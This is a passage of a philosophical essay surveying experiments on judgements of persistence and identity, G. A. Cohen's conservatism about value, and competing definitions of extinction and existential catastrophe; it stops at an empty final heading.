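In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. He survived but became notably crueller, and some friends and relatives said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers have often taken this as evidence that a person who changes enough seems to stop existing.

In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) tested whether the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. Half of his 140 participants read about a kind man called Phineas who became cruel after such an accident, and the other half read about a cruel man who became kind. Participants then read two opinions about what had happened. Art thought that Phineas had changed but was still the same person, and Bart thought that Phineas no longer existed and that a different person had taken his place. Participants rated whom they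 agreed with on a scale from 1 (strongly with Art) to 7 (strongly with Bart).

The average was 2.61 when Phineas improved and 3.26 when he got worse. The difference is fairly small (0.36 standard deviations), but the size of the change can't easily explain it, since the distance between kind and cruel is the same in both directions. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so participants in both groups tended to think that Phineas had survived, but they were less sure when he became cruel.

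Tobia found a similar gap with a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman plans to give his land to the peasants and asks his wife to treat him as a different man if he ever loses his socialist ideals. The average rating was 3.63 when he lost those ideals, and 2.85 in a reversed version in which he began with anti-socialist ideals and lost them.

In *Normative judgments and individual essence*, De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern for things other than people. In their first study, 234 participants each read about a physics paper, a university, a conference, a nation or a band. The band, for example, went from writing mostly moving songs to mostly superficial ones, or the reverse, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was no longer the same band. Across the five stories, the average was 5.67 after a change for the worse and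 4.99 after a change for the better. Both averages are on the "no longer the same" side, unlike Tobia's averages for people, so people seem to find it easier to say that a band has ended than that a person has.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether people with different values would disagree about survival. In one story, a scouting club that gave compulsory Christian lessons on some of its trips either extended them to almost all trips or dropped them. In another, a conference came to focus almost entirely on either climate change or military technology. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that the club or conference had ended when it became more conservative, and less likely when it became more liberal. The correlations were about 0.25, so political views accounted for only around 6% of the variation in answers. Even so, people who knew the same facts about the club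 could disagree about whether it still existed, and their politics helped predict their answers.

### What the thing was really about

A third study, with 216 participants, looked for an explanation. People again thought that a thing was less likely to survive getting worse. They nearly all agreed that the changed nation was still a nation and the changed band still a band, so they weren't reasoning that a bad band isn't a band. But they were more likely to say that a thing that had got worse no longer reflected the "true essence" of the original, and a statistical analysis suggested that this explained much of the effect. This evidence is weaker than it may look, because "it no longer reflects the essence of the original" is close in meaning to "it is no longer the same".

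The fourth study is more informative because it changed what participants believed about an institution's essence. 640 people read about the Iserlohn Institute, a fictional school in Nazi Germany that taught both academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Half read that academic subjects were its real essence and the ideology a thin veneer, and half read the opposite. In the story, a new rector then dropped either the academic or the ideological courses. The table gives participants' average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the institute was no longer the same.

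| The institute's essence | After it dropped the academic subjects | After it dropped the Nazi ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 6.00 | 4.45 |
| Nazi ideology | 4.04 | 5.46 |

When Nazi ideology was the institute's essence, participants thought the institute was more likely to survive a change for the worse than a change for the better. They can't simply have been using "it no longer exists" to complain about the change, since few people would complain that an institute had stopped teaching antisemitism.

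The table also suggests a way to report survival neutrally. Averaged across the two rows, agreement was 5.02 when the institute got worse and about 4.96 when it improved. Once participants had read in the story what the institute was essentially about, whether they would approve of the change made almost no difference overall. A historian could therefore use a conditional like those Holroyd recommends: "If the institute was essentially a school of Nazi ideology, it ended when it dropped those courses."

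But historians don't find a thing's essence stated in the archives. When the story left the essence open, participants seem to have assumed that the good features were the essential ones. Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, found a related tendency in a preregistered replication with 803 Americans, who thought that morally good changes reflected a person's "true self" more than bad changes did. The effect was roughly half as large as in the original experiment, and participants' politics made much more difference. They didn't ask whether anyone had stopped existing, so their result supports only the claim that people tend to see good features as the deeper ones.

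### A pulverised rock and a school without lessons

De Freitas and colleagues suspected that their results depended on what people thought each thing was for. Rose had already studied how purpose affects judgments of survival in *Persistence Through Function Preservation*. Participants read about a rock whose function was to provide minerals for certain micro-organisms. The rock was either dented or ground to powder, and it either went on providing minerals or stopped. Participants were much more inclined to say that the rock had survived if it kept its function. Whether it was dented or ground to powder made no detectable difference.

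In *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, Rose, Schaffer and Tobia compared the influence of purpose with that of improvement. They used the Iserlohn Institute again, but in some versions the rector ended all teaching and turned the institute into an organisation that helped Jews or into a chemical weapons laboratory. The institute could therefore get better or worse whether or not it kept its purpose. The table shows the results of this and three similar experiments as partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in answers a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors. Rose and colleagues count 0.14 or more as large and less than 0.06 as small.

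| Story | Keeping or losing the purpose | Getting better or worse |
|---|---|---|
| University | 0.146 | 0.034 |
| Band | 0.222 | 0.030 |
| Physics paper | 0.142 | No significant effect |
| Hedge trimmer | 0.050 | No significant effect |

Purpose mattered more in every story. Improvement had no clear effect for the physics paper, even though De Freitas and colleagues had included a similar paper among their five examples. Its influence therefore isn't equally reliable for everything.

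However, the comparison isn't entirely fair. An institute that stops teaching has changed more than one that drops half its courses, and a physics paper that becomes a literary work has changed more than one that loses its best arguments. Some participants might have said the institute or the paper no longer existed because so little of it was left, whatever they thought about its purpose.

Rose and colleagues rely most on a second set of experiments. Participants rated whether the thing had survived, whether the change fitted its purpose, and how good it was morally. A computer program then searched for the pattern of cause and effect that best fitted the answers. In the best pattern for all four stories, only the judgement about purpose directly affected the judgement about survival. For the university and the paper, moral judgements affected judgements about survival indirectly, by changing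 what people thought about purpose. For the band and the hedge trimmer, moral judgements had no effect on judgements about survival in the best pattern.

Such a search relies on correlations between answers that the same people gave at about the same time, so it can't establish causes as firmly as changing one factor at a time would. For the band, a simpler analysis found that moral ratings also predicted judgements of survival, though less strongly than purpose ratings did. In the program's model, the survival judgement influenced the moral rating. Rose and colleagues found that a model with the influence running the other way fitted the data poorly.

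### Whether purpose is neutral

If purpose explains judgements of survival, those judgements might seem not to depend on values. Someone who hates nerve gas can know what it is for and can tell when a shell no longer serves that purpose. A designer's intentions are also facts about the designer. Rose and colleagues mention an experiment in which people judged that an object shaped like a lampshade was really an umbrella once they learned that its designer had meant it to keep off the rain.

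But their own results make purpose look less neutral. In all four stories, participants thought a change for the better fitted the thing's purpose more closely than a change for the worse. For the paper, the averages were 3.42 and 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 7. Rose and colleagues suggest that people have a "normatively laden" idea of what things are for, and so see improvement as keeping a thing true to its purpose. They expect the effect to reverse for something with an evil purpose, such as a weapon, but they didn't test this.

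A purpose is probably more neutral if someone has recorded it. A school may have a founding charter that a surveyor can read without approving of the school. The village has no charter, so she would have to choose a purpose for it, which is hardly more neutral than deciding what made it good as a village.

### Part of the concept, or a distortion of it

Tobia offers two interpretations of his results. On the first, whether a change is for better or worse really helps determine whether a person survives it. Becoming cruel could then help to end a person in a way that becoming kind could not. "He no longer exists" would be value-laden, and the surveyor couldn't make it neutral by choosing her words more carefully.

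On the second view, direction is irrelevant to survival, and people who let it affect their answers are mistaken or exaggerating. Someone who says "I am not myself today", for example, doesn't mean that they have ceased to exist. If this is right, survival could still be neutral even though people often misjudge it. Jurors might guess that a car was going faster if they knew the driver was drunk, but that wouldn't make speed an evaluative concept.

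The first interpretation has some awkward consequences. If values are part of what it is for the scouting club to survive, a liberal and a conservative who disagree about compulsory prayers may also disagree about whether the club still exists. Either one of them is wrong about the club's survival because he is wrong about religion, or the club exists for one and not for the other. Tobia also notes that a person who becomes cruel seems to keep his family ties, property and unpaid taxes. That would be strange if becoming cruel meant that he no longer existed.

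His example of *Flowers for Algernon*, a novel by Daniel Keyes, raises a further difficulty. Charlie Gordon has a mental disability, becomes highly intelligent after surgery, and then loses that intelligence. Tobia thinks readers tend to see Charlie as the same person after the operation, but to see his decline as a kind of death. If both reactions are right, the man at the end of the book is not the same person as the man at the beginning, although the two are very much alike.

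Some of the people who ran the experiments defend the second interpretation. Rose (2017), in *Cognitive Science for the Revisionary Metaphysician*, argues that ordinary judgements about persistence rest on a mistaken tendency to see purposes everywhere, and that philosophers should dismiss them. Rose and colleagues cite evidence that even professional physicists are more likely to accept purpose-based explanations of nature when they have to answer quickly. College-educated adults sometimes accept such explanations too, agreeing, for example, that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. Two of the three researchers think this evidence discredits judgements about survival that depend on purposes.

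They may be right about rocks, which aren't for anything, but the argument is less convincing for schools and hedge trimmers, which people made for a reason. A corrected idea of survival would also have the same practical drawback as Boorse's "disease", since readers will interpret "the village still exists" in the ordinary way unless the surveyor explains the corrected meaning.

### Survival or similarity

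Participants may not have been thinking about survival at all. "She's not the same person" can mean that a friend has come back from a year abroad with new opinions, or that the woman at the door is her twin. Philosophers say that the friend has changed qualitatively but is numerically the same person, whereas the twins are numerically different people however similar they look. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) reports an objection from Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, who think that research on moral change has confused the two. A man who loses his conscience is very different from before, but he is still numerically the same person.

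Some languages make the difference easier to express. In Lithuanian, *tas pats* can mean numerically the same, and *toks pats* can mean the same in qualities. Everett and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lithuanians were more willing to say that someone who had lost his memories was the same person when the question specified the sense.

In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues found a way to ask the question in English. They repeated Tobia's experiment, adding that Phineas grew up in Brooklyn, and found almost the same gap as he had, with averages of 3.32 after Phineas got worse and 2.65 after he improved. They then asked how many people the story described, not counting Art, Bart and the doctors. Among the 268 participants in the analysis, 92% of those who read that he became cruel answered "one", as did 93% of those who read that he became kind. Participants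 also tended to agree that the man after the accident was born in Brooklyn and had once had the opposite character.

A second experiment gave similar results for a man called Jim, who received replacement brain tissue after a car accident. Participants were less willing to say that he was "still Jim" if he had no moral conscience after the operation than if his mind was unchanged. But at least 86% counted one person in each of these cases, and also when he had no memories.

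This is strong evidence that most people don't think a person stops existing when he becomes cruel. It also means that Tobia's careful description of Bart's view failed to make participants think about numerical identity, even though it said that Phineas "does not exist anymore". If a surveyor wrote "the village no longer exists", some readers might likewise take her to mean only that it had changed a great deal.

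Everett and colleagues defend the earlier research by asking about duties. If people think someone has become a different person, they should also think they no longer owe him what they owed the original. In their first study, 290 participants imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger. When nothing else had changed, 76% said that the patient with the loved one's brain was the loved one. This fell to 63% when both patients had lost their memories and 51% when both had lost their consciences. Participants then learned that there was only enough medicine for one patient. Most chose the one with the loved one's brain, but more chose to save neither when both had lost their consciences.

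Everett and colleagues think this shows that people were judging something like identity. But a person might hesitate to save a patient with no conscience because he could be dangerous, while still believing that he was her brother. The percentages are harder to dismiss. When both patients had lost their consciences, 40% of participants said that neither was their loved one, compared with 18% when nothing else had changed. The case was unusual, however, because a brain and a body had already been separated. Participants who were unsure which patient was their loved one may have relied on character more than they would when judging a man who had only had an accident.

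### Two senses of being Phineas

In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe accepts that people know the man after the accident is Phineas. His bank would still let him withdraw money even though he had become cruel. Knobe wants to explain why people are still drawn to say that he isn't really Phineas.

He answers that people apply some concepts, which he calls dual character concepts, in two ways. For example, if a physics professor runs experiments and writes papers but ignores any evidence against her favourite theory, people tend to agree that she is a scientist in one sense, but also that ultimately she isn't a scientist at all. They base the first judgement on her job and the second on the values they think science is about. "Friend" and "poem" work the same way, but "second cousin" doesn't, because nobody says that a woman is a second cousin in one sense but fails to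 live up to what being a second cousin really means.

Knobe thinks that "Phineas" can also work this way. He asked 205 people to rate their agreement with the statement that there is a sense in which the man is clearly still Phineas, but that ultimately he is not truly Phineas at all. Average agreement was 5.5 out of 7 when Phineas had become cruel and 4.6 when he had become kind. Participants agreed with this statement more than Tobia's participants had agreed with Bart, perhaps because they no longer had to deny that the man was Phineas in the ordinary sense. The wording may also have raised agreement, because Knobe asked them to think about "what it really means to be Phineas", which naturally suggests Phineas's character.

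On Knobe's account, people who say "He isn't really Phineas" mean that Phineas no longer lives up to what he stood for. This criticism makes sense only if the man *is* Phineas, since nobody would criticise Barack Obama for failing to be Phineas. If so, saying "it's no longer the same" in the evaluative sense presupposes that the thing has survived in the plainer sense. Knobe supports this with a study about patients with dementia who had earlier signed instructions about their medical treatment. Participants were no less willing to apply the instructions to a patient who had lost her good traits than to one who had lost her bad traits, so they don't seem to have thought that a different person had signed the instructions.

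If Knobe is right, the surveyor can use the plain sense and leave the other to her readers. She could report that the village still exists, and a villager who missed the church could add, without contradicting her, that it isn't really the same village any more.

The plain sense is easier to apply to Phineas than to a village, because a living body connects the man before the accident to the man after it. Schwenkler and colleagues tested only stories about people, but researchers could run a similar experiment asking participants how many villages the dam story describes. If nearly everyone answered "one", whatever they thought of the new houses, that would suggest people have a plain sense of survival for villages too. If the answers depended on whether participants preferred the old valley or the new estate, the surveyor would have good reason to avoid "still exists".

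She could also look for the village's equivalent of a bank account. If the parish council moved with the residents, kept its debts and went on holding the same elections, a clerk could confirm that the parish still existed without knowing whether anyone was happy there. But this would show only that the parish had survived as a legal body. A council can go on existing on paper after its last resident has left, and few people would count that as the village surviving.

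## Whether replacing a thing with something as good is a loss

People in the valley could all agree that the old wetland no longer exists and still disagree about whether its end was a loss. Suppose the company's new marsh has the same area and the same species, and filters as much water. One ecologist might say the company has completely made up for the damage. Another might say that the region has lost one wetland and gained another, and that the gain doesn't cancel the loss.

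### Cohen's defence of existing value

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who was an egalitarian in politics, defended the second ecologist's attitude shortly before his death. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, describes it as a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when people could replace the thing with something more valuable. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, turns this into a principle, which says roughly:

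*If a valuable thing exists, people have a reason to keep it, even if they could put something equally good or better in its place.*

The reason to preserve a valuable thing can't be a reason to maximise value, since destroying the thing might do that. Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021) quotes Cohen's complaint that someone who happily swaps a fine statue for a slightly better one treats the first as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", caring about its beauty but not about the statue itself.

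Most people already think this way about those they love. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Nebel points out that Job still had reason to regret what happened, however good the new children were. Cohen makes the more controversial claim that statues, colleges and traditions deserve something like the same loyalty.

Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value it contains. In particular valuing, a person values it as the particular valuable thing it is. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) gives the example of Michelangelo's *David*, which people could value in this way without any special connection to it. In personal valuing, a person values a thing because of its relation to her. A bride may keep her wedding dress even though a shop sells finer ones, but a stranger who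 found it in a charity shop would not have this reason to keep it.

A villager who learned to skate on the old wetland could value it personally, and an ecologist from another country could value it as a particular wetland. A relational account of destruction can easily cover the villager's loss, because the flooding took away something she wanted. It has more trouble with particular value, which on Cohen's view doesn't depend on anyone's wants.

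### A painting worth 10 and a painting worth 11

Suppose a gallery owns a painting worth 10 on a scale of artistic value that everyone accepts. An artist offers to scrape the canvas clean and paint a picture worth 11. No other canvas will do, so the gallery can't have both. A maximiser, who cares only about the total, approves because 11 is more than 10. Her view is impartial in that it gives an existing painting no advantage over a possible one.

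The same view has harsher consequences when applied to people. Nebel notes that classical utilitarians think it can be right to end a worthwhile life to create a new one. Most of them would add that killing usually has other bad effects, but this doesn't explain why there would be anything to regret about a replacement without those effects.

Cohen's conserver objects to scraping the canvas, but she would allow it for a sufficiently better painting. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, calls the bias "non-absolute". Suppose, for example, that the conserver adds a bonus of 3 to the value of whichever painting already exists. She would then refuse a replacement worth 11 or 12 but accept one worth 14. According to Pugh and colleagues, Cohen thought that justice always outweighs the bias, and that someone who is right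 to replace a thing should still lament it. So the conserver and the maximiser would both accept the painting worth 14, but only the conserver would think there was something to mourn.

The bonus would move to the new painting once the gallery had it:

| Which painting exists now | Old painting | New painting | What the conserver prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old one | 10 + 3 = 13 | 11 | The old one |
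| The new one | 10 | 11 + 3 = 14 | The new one |

No single ranking of the two paintings fits both rows. Nebel observes that the conserver never holds both preferences at once, so they need not be inconsistent. He uses an idea from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that a preference can be relative to a reference point, in this case the painting already hanging in the gallery.

A critic could share the conserver's reluctance but explain it differently. An old painting may be worth more than 10 because of its age or fame, in which case a maximiser should keep it too. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that people's judgements about Cohen's examples don't favour his principle over ordinary views of value. It also offers a new example that does favour his principle, for readers who share his attitude.

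Pugh and colleagues suspect that much of our reluctance to replace a thing comes from its history. They imagine that Michelangelo could make an even better statue, *Eve*, but only by destroying *David* for its rare material. This seems wrong. They then imagine that he has enough material for both, finishes *Eve*, and immediately wants to destroy it to make something better still. This seems much easier to accept, although *Eve* exists just as *David* does. If they are right, existence alone adds at most a little to a thing's value, and people object to destroying *David* mainly because it has been admired for centuries.

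Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, offers an explanation that a maximiser could accept. People become attached to things that form part of their lives, and losing them hurts. If visitors' distress at losing the old painting counts for 2, replacing it lowers the total from 10 to 9. But this explanation gives no reason to preserve a forgotten masterpiece in a sealed vault, whereas Cohen's principle does.

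### What an inventory cannot show

Suppose a machine can copy a painting perfectly. One gallery keeps its painting, while another burns an identical one and hangs a copy in its place. An inventory of either gallery would list one painting, with the same colours on the same kind of canvas. If the copy is just as good, the maximiser has no reason to ask for more information. The conserver does, because she thinks only the second gallery has lost something.

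The second gallery's curator could write "copy" in the inventory, but that would record the painting's history. Many words that seem to describe only the present also describe the past. A widow, for example, is a woman whose spouse has died, and nobody could discover that by examining only her present condition.

Even with a "before" column, a table can miss the replacement. If the new marsh has the same area as the old wetland, a table for the whole region will show 40 hectares before and 40 hectares after, as it would if the company had never built the dam. To show the difference, the surveyor has to track each wetland separately: "The company flooded the wetland in this valley and dug a marsh of the same size in the next." This sentence expresses no regret, though she needs to know the wetland's persistence conditions to be sure the marsh is a different wetland.

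She also has to decide how far back to go. Cohen was fond of All Souls College, Oxford, and wanted it to keep its identity. Nebel imagines that the college admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label, but could immediately reverse these changes. Cohen's principle protects what exists, so if the new All Souls has some value, the principle gives people a reason to keep it as it is and no reason to restore the old one. Nebel thinks a conservative should want to restore the old college instead.

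The valley could present the same problem, because a history also needs a baseline. Fifty years after the flooding, the reservoir might have its own herons and a fishing club, and the company might propose to drain it. Draining it would look like the destruction of a lake in a history that began the day after the flooding, but like the restoration of a valley in one that began a century earlier.

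### Status quo bias and the reversal test

*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, calls Cohen's view a "direct theoretical embodiment" of status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define this bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. One of their examples is a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Customers chose between six combinations of reliability and price:

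| Customers' present service | Chose to keep it | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Less reliable | 58.3% | 5.8% |

Both groups mostly preferred what they had, just as the conserver prefers whichever painting is already on the wall.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for detecting the bias and apply it to opponents of technologies that would raise human intelligence:

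1. Someone thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her whether lowering it would be good. She will probably say that this would be bad too.
3. She therefore thinks that the present level is better than those slightly above and below it.
4. Intelligence could have had many different levels, and few of them can be peaks of this kind, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one.
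5. Unless she can explain why it is, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test allows for good explanations. For example, the United States might reasonably keep its non-metric units if changing them cost more than it was worth.

The conserver seems to fail the test, because she would object to replacing the painting with one worth 9 as well as with one worth 11. Nebel accepts that conservatism about value favours the status quo but denies that this makes it irrational. The conserver objects to both changes because each would destroy something valuable, not because she thinks 10 is a specially good number. With her bonus, keeping the painting scores 13, compared with 11 and 9 for the replacements. If the gallery had started with a different painting, keeping that one would have scored highest, so it is no coincidence that the existing painting comes out best.

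His reply doesn't excuse every preference for the status quo. An unreliable electricity supply, for example, isn't something to cherish. Nebel also imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, at no cost and without causing any accidents. Many people would say that the fact that people already drive on the left gives Parliament no reason to refuse.

Nebel says he hasn't given a new argument for Cohen's principle, so his reply won't persuade someone who thinks the principle is a product of the bias. But it does show that the test can refute the principle only if we assume that existing things deserve no special loyalty. Bostrom and Ord had mostly set aside the possibility that a state's value depends on how it came about, and the conserver's objection to the copied painting depends on that possibility.

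Their second thought experiment is harder for a conservative. A poison enters the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, so people use gene therapy to restore their intelligence to its old level. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become cleverer than anyone was before, but it would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Nebel suggested that a rise in intelligence might degrade existing ways of life. A rise caused by clean water would presumably degrade them just as much, so either this is a very weak reason against raising intelligence or it matters whether people cause a change or merely let it happen.

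### Reasons to keep humanity going

Cohen applied his principle to human beings. Pugh and colleagues report that he saw reason to preserve them as they are, both because they have a certain kind of value and because "they are us". He would not have removed all their bad traits, partly because he thought those traits were part of what people cherish. Pugh and colleagues object that future people don't yet exist, so they can't have the particular value that existing things have. The argument from that value covers future people only if humanity itself counts as an existing thing.

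Humanity is a strange case for a theory about replacement because almost everyone now alive will be dead in a century, so humanity can survive only if new people take their place.

The philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick both argue that people have reason to make sure this happens. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagines a person who knows that she will live a long life and that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after she dies. He thinks she would be dismayed and would see less point in much of what she had cared about, such as finding a cure for cancer. He concludes that what people value now depends heavily on others living after them. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he adds that people who love humanity, or value things that only later generations can sustain, already have reasons to want those generations to exist.

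Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) appeals instead to the value of humanity for its own sake. He contrasts this with the view that humanity should survive because more happy lives are better than fewer. On that view, a future with twenty billion happy people is better than one with ten billion, other things being equal. Frick's reason for preserving humanity doesn't imply this, since humanity survives in both futures.

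Cohen, Scheffler and Frick disagree about where such reasons come from. For Cohen, a valuable thing's particular value gives people a reason to preserve it even if nobody cares about it. For Scheffler, as Nebel explains, the reason depends on people's attachment to the thing, and nobody can be attached to a substitute that doesn't exist yet. Someone who felt nothing for humanity would therefore lack this reason to preserve it. Frick's reason, like Cohen's, doesn't depend on attachment. But it concerns humanity as a whole, so it is compatible with one generation replacing another, whereas Cohen's principle is mainly a reason not to exchange an existing thing for a better one.

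A maximiser can also want humanity to survive if she expects future lives to be good. She is most likely to disagree with Scheffler and Frick about a future in which something else, such as a population of AI systems, replaces humanity and has even better lives. To judge how things had gone by the year 2300, she would mostly need to know how many happy beings there were, but Frick would also need to know whether humanity had continued.

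### Who can use which record

A description can include history without favouring Cohen's side. A writer could slant it by spending three pages on the burning of a painting and one line on the copy, but a plain record that the second gallery burned its painting and hung a perfect copy is useful to both sides. The maximiser can ignore the fire and value what is on the wall, but a conserver given only a list of what is on the wall cannot tell that there was a fire. A format that records only end states therefore favours the maximiser, even if every entry is true and neutrally worded.

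## How extinction and existential catastrophe are defined

Writers on AI risk usually describe the worst outcomes by their end state, such as no humans alive, or humans alive but permanently controlled by a dictator or a machine. They disagree about how to group these outcomes. Some group them by how much value the world would lose, while others count the people left alive, much as the IUCN's assessors do for other species.

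### Lost potential and lost value

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord both define existential catastrophe in terms of potential, and Greaves (2023) compares their definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Bostrom (2013) defines it as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020) defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left.

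Both definitions contain the word "destruction", but they are value-laden because of the word "potential". A block of marble could become a statue or a heap of gravel. A sculptor who says that a crack has destroyed its potential is thinking of the statue. Similarly, nobody can tell whether humanity has lost its potential without deciding which futures would have been worth having. Bostrom makes the need for this judgment explicit by including the word "desirable", while Ord leaves it implicit.

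"Humanity" in these definitions can include more than *Homo sapiens*. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a blog post, points out that Ord's definition extends to humanity's "descendants". Greaves uses "humanity" as shorthand for intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. She thinks that if another species or AI replaced humans, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the replacements were intelligent and sentient too.

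In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a definition that doesn't use the word "potential". They defined an existential catastrophe as the loss of "a large fraction of expected value", where expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. Greaves prefers this approach, and measures the fraction against what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly.

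This benchmark works only for people who think that extinction would be extremely bad. Greaves mentions some who don't, either because they don't think it is a loss if future people never exist, or because they think the world would be better without humans, who do so much harm to animals. Such a person might still regard a permanent worldwide dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but she would need another way to say how bad an event has to be to count as one.

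### Before or after the event

One of Greaves's examples is a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humans die out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. Suppose that immediate extinction scores 0 and that the future had an expected value of 100 before the takeover. Afterwards, the future is worth 5 if the regime lasts and 100 if it falls. Its expected value is now

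*0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95*

The takeover has therefore removed about 94% of the expected value. Greaves says a "large fraction" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%, and the takeover is an existential catastrophe by either threshold.

The verdict changes if "potential" means the value of the best future that is still possible. The regime might fall, so the best possible future is about as good as it was before, and humanity has lost almost no potential. Greaves thinks this reading fails even for extinction, because a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom, so strictly speaking extinction rules nothing out. Ord has also considered reading "potential" as the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves replies that in many of the catastrophes people fear, including lasting dictatorships, humanity doesn't act well. She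 concludes that the best reading of "potential" makes it equivalent to expected value.

A definition could instead use the value that the world actually loses. On that definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe if the regime lasts, but not if people overthrow it after twenty years. Nobody living under the regime could be sure whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. On the expected-value definition, it is one even if people later overthrow the regime. Greaves suggests that one could call the regime's unlikely fall an "existential eucatastrophe", Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term for an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

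Judging by results also means that ordinary acts can count as existential catastrophes. Helping a stranger across a road slightly changes when he gets home, and eventually which people are born. If one of those people founds a permanent dictatorship a century later, helping the stranger counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong. Counting only losses that are part of the event itself would exclude such cases, but it would also exclude extinction, since most of what people fear losing lies in the centuries afterwards.

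### Which probabilities

Under an expected-value definition, two people with the same values can still disagree about whether an event is an existential catastrophe, because they may assign different probabilities. Greaves favours evidential probabilities, which are those a person's evidence supports, whether or not they have worked them out. The answer then depends on whose evidence is used and when.

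How the event enters the calculation also matters. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, while everyone else still hopes for a revolution. When people discover this years later, the future looks far worse to them. If an existential catastrophe is defined only by how good the future looks given the event, the discovery itself counts as a catastrophe. Most people would probably say the catastrophe happened earlier, when the regime secured its power.

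To get this result, Greaves asks what the event would cause. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Similarly, discovering that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent. Philosophers use "conditioning" for the calculation based on evidence and "counterfactual imaging" for the one based on what the event would cause.

Another option is to use objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. The chance of a revolution fell when the regime secured its power, whether or not anybody noticed. But it is hard to choose which theory should determine the chances. If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the actual future always had a probability of 1 and no event changes it. Historians and political scientists use less fundamental descriptions, on which it makes sense to say that nuclear war had a substantial chance during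 the Cuban missile crisis. Greaves doubts that there is a single right level of description, which is partly why she prefers evidential probabilities.

### Whether a definition could avoid values

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, partly because scientists often avoid explicit evaluations. Greaves sees no clear advantage in either kind of definition for people who disagree about values. They could agree on a descriptive definition and on which events meet it, but still disagree about how bad those events are. If the definition were evaluative, they could agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. But for collecting forecasts, the descriptive definition seems much better, because forecasters with different values would at least be estimating the probability of the same thing.

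Greaves thinks people can make a definition more descriptive by adding conditions that pick out the cases they care about. Suppose a sadist creates an enormous number of people this century who all live in torment, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. With enough victims, the expected loss could equal that from extinction. Requiring the loss to be permanent would exclude this case and focus attention on more realistic ones. But Greaves says that anyone who adds such a condition relies on their own beliefs about what is likely and what matters.

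Greaves classes only one group of existing definitions as purely descriptive, those that refer to premature extinction, and even these may not be entirely descriptive. A birth is called premature because pregnancies normally last about forty weeks, but there is no normal length for the history of intelligent life. Greaves includes "premature" because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable, and extinction at that point would be nobody's failure. If humanity died out peacefully in a billion years, with many billions of habitable years left, people would probably decide whether its end was premature by asking whether the remaining years would have been worth having.

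### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, which is a process, from being extinct, which is the state that follows. Different processes can lead to the same state. If a virus killed everyone in a week, humanity would go extinct violently. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would go extinct over about 120 years without anyone dying early.

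Reporting the process of extinction separately from the outcome helps readers who disagree about ethics. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it would involve, so they would need to know about the process. Derek Parfit thought the loss of the future was far worse. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone, and argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. Readers who agree with him would mainly want to know whether anyone survived.

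Torres also distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If humans gradually evolved into another species, or built AI systems that outlived them, the extinction could be terminal but not final. Anyone who uses these terms has to say what counts as a successor. Few people would count rats living in abandoned cities, but they might disagree about a power station that kept running by itself.

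A further category, normative extinction, covers cases where humanity's successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. The word "ought" makes this category openly value-laden. A neutral writer could report that humans had died out and that their AI successors were not conscious, if she somehow knew this, and let readers decide whether the successors ought to have been conscious.

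### Counting people

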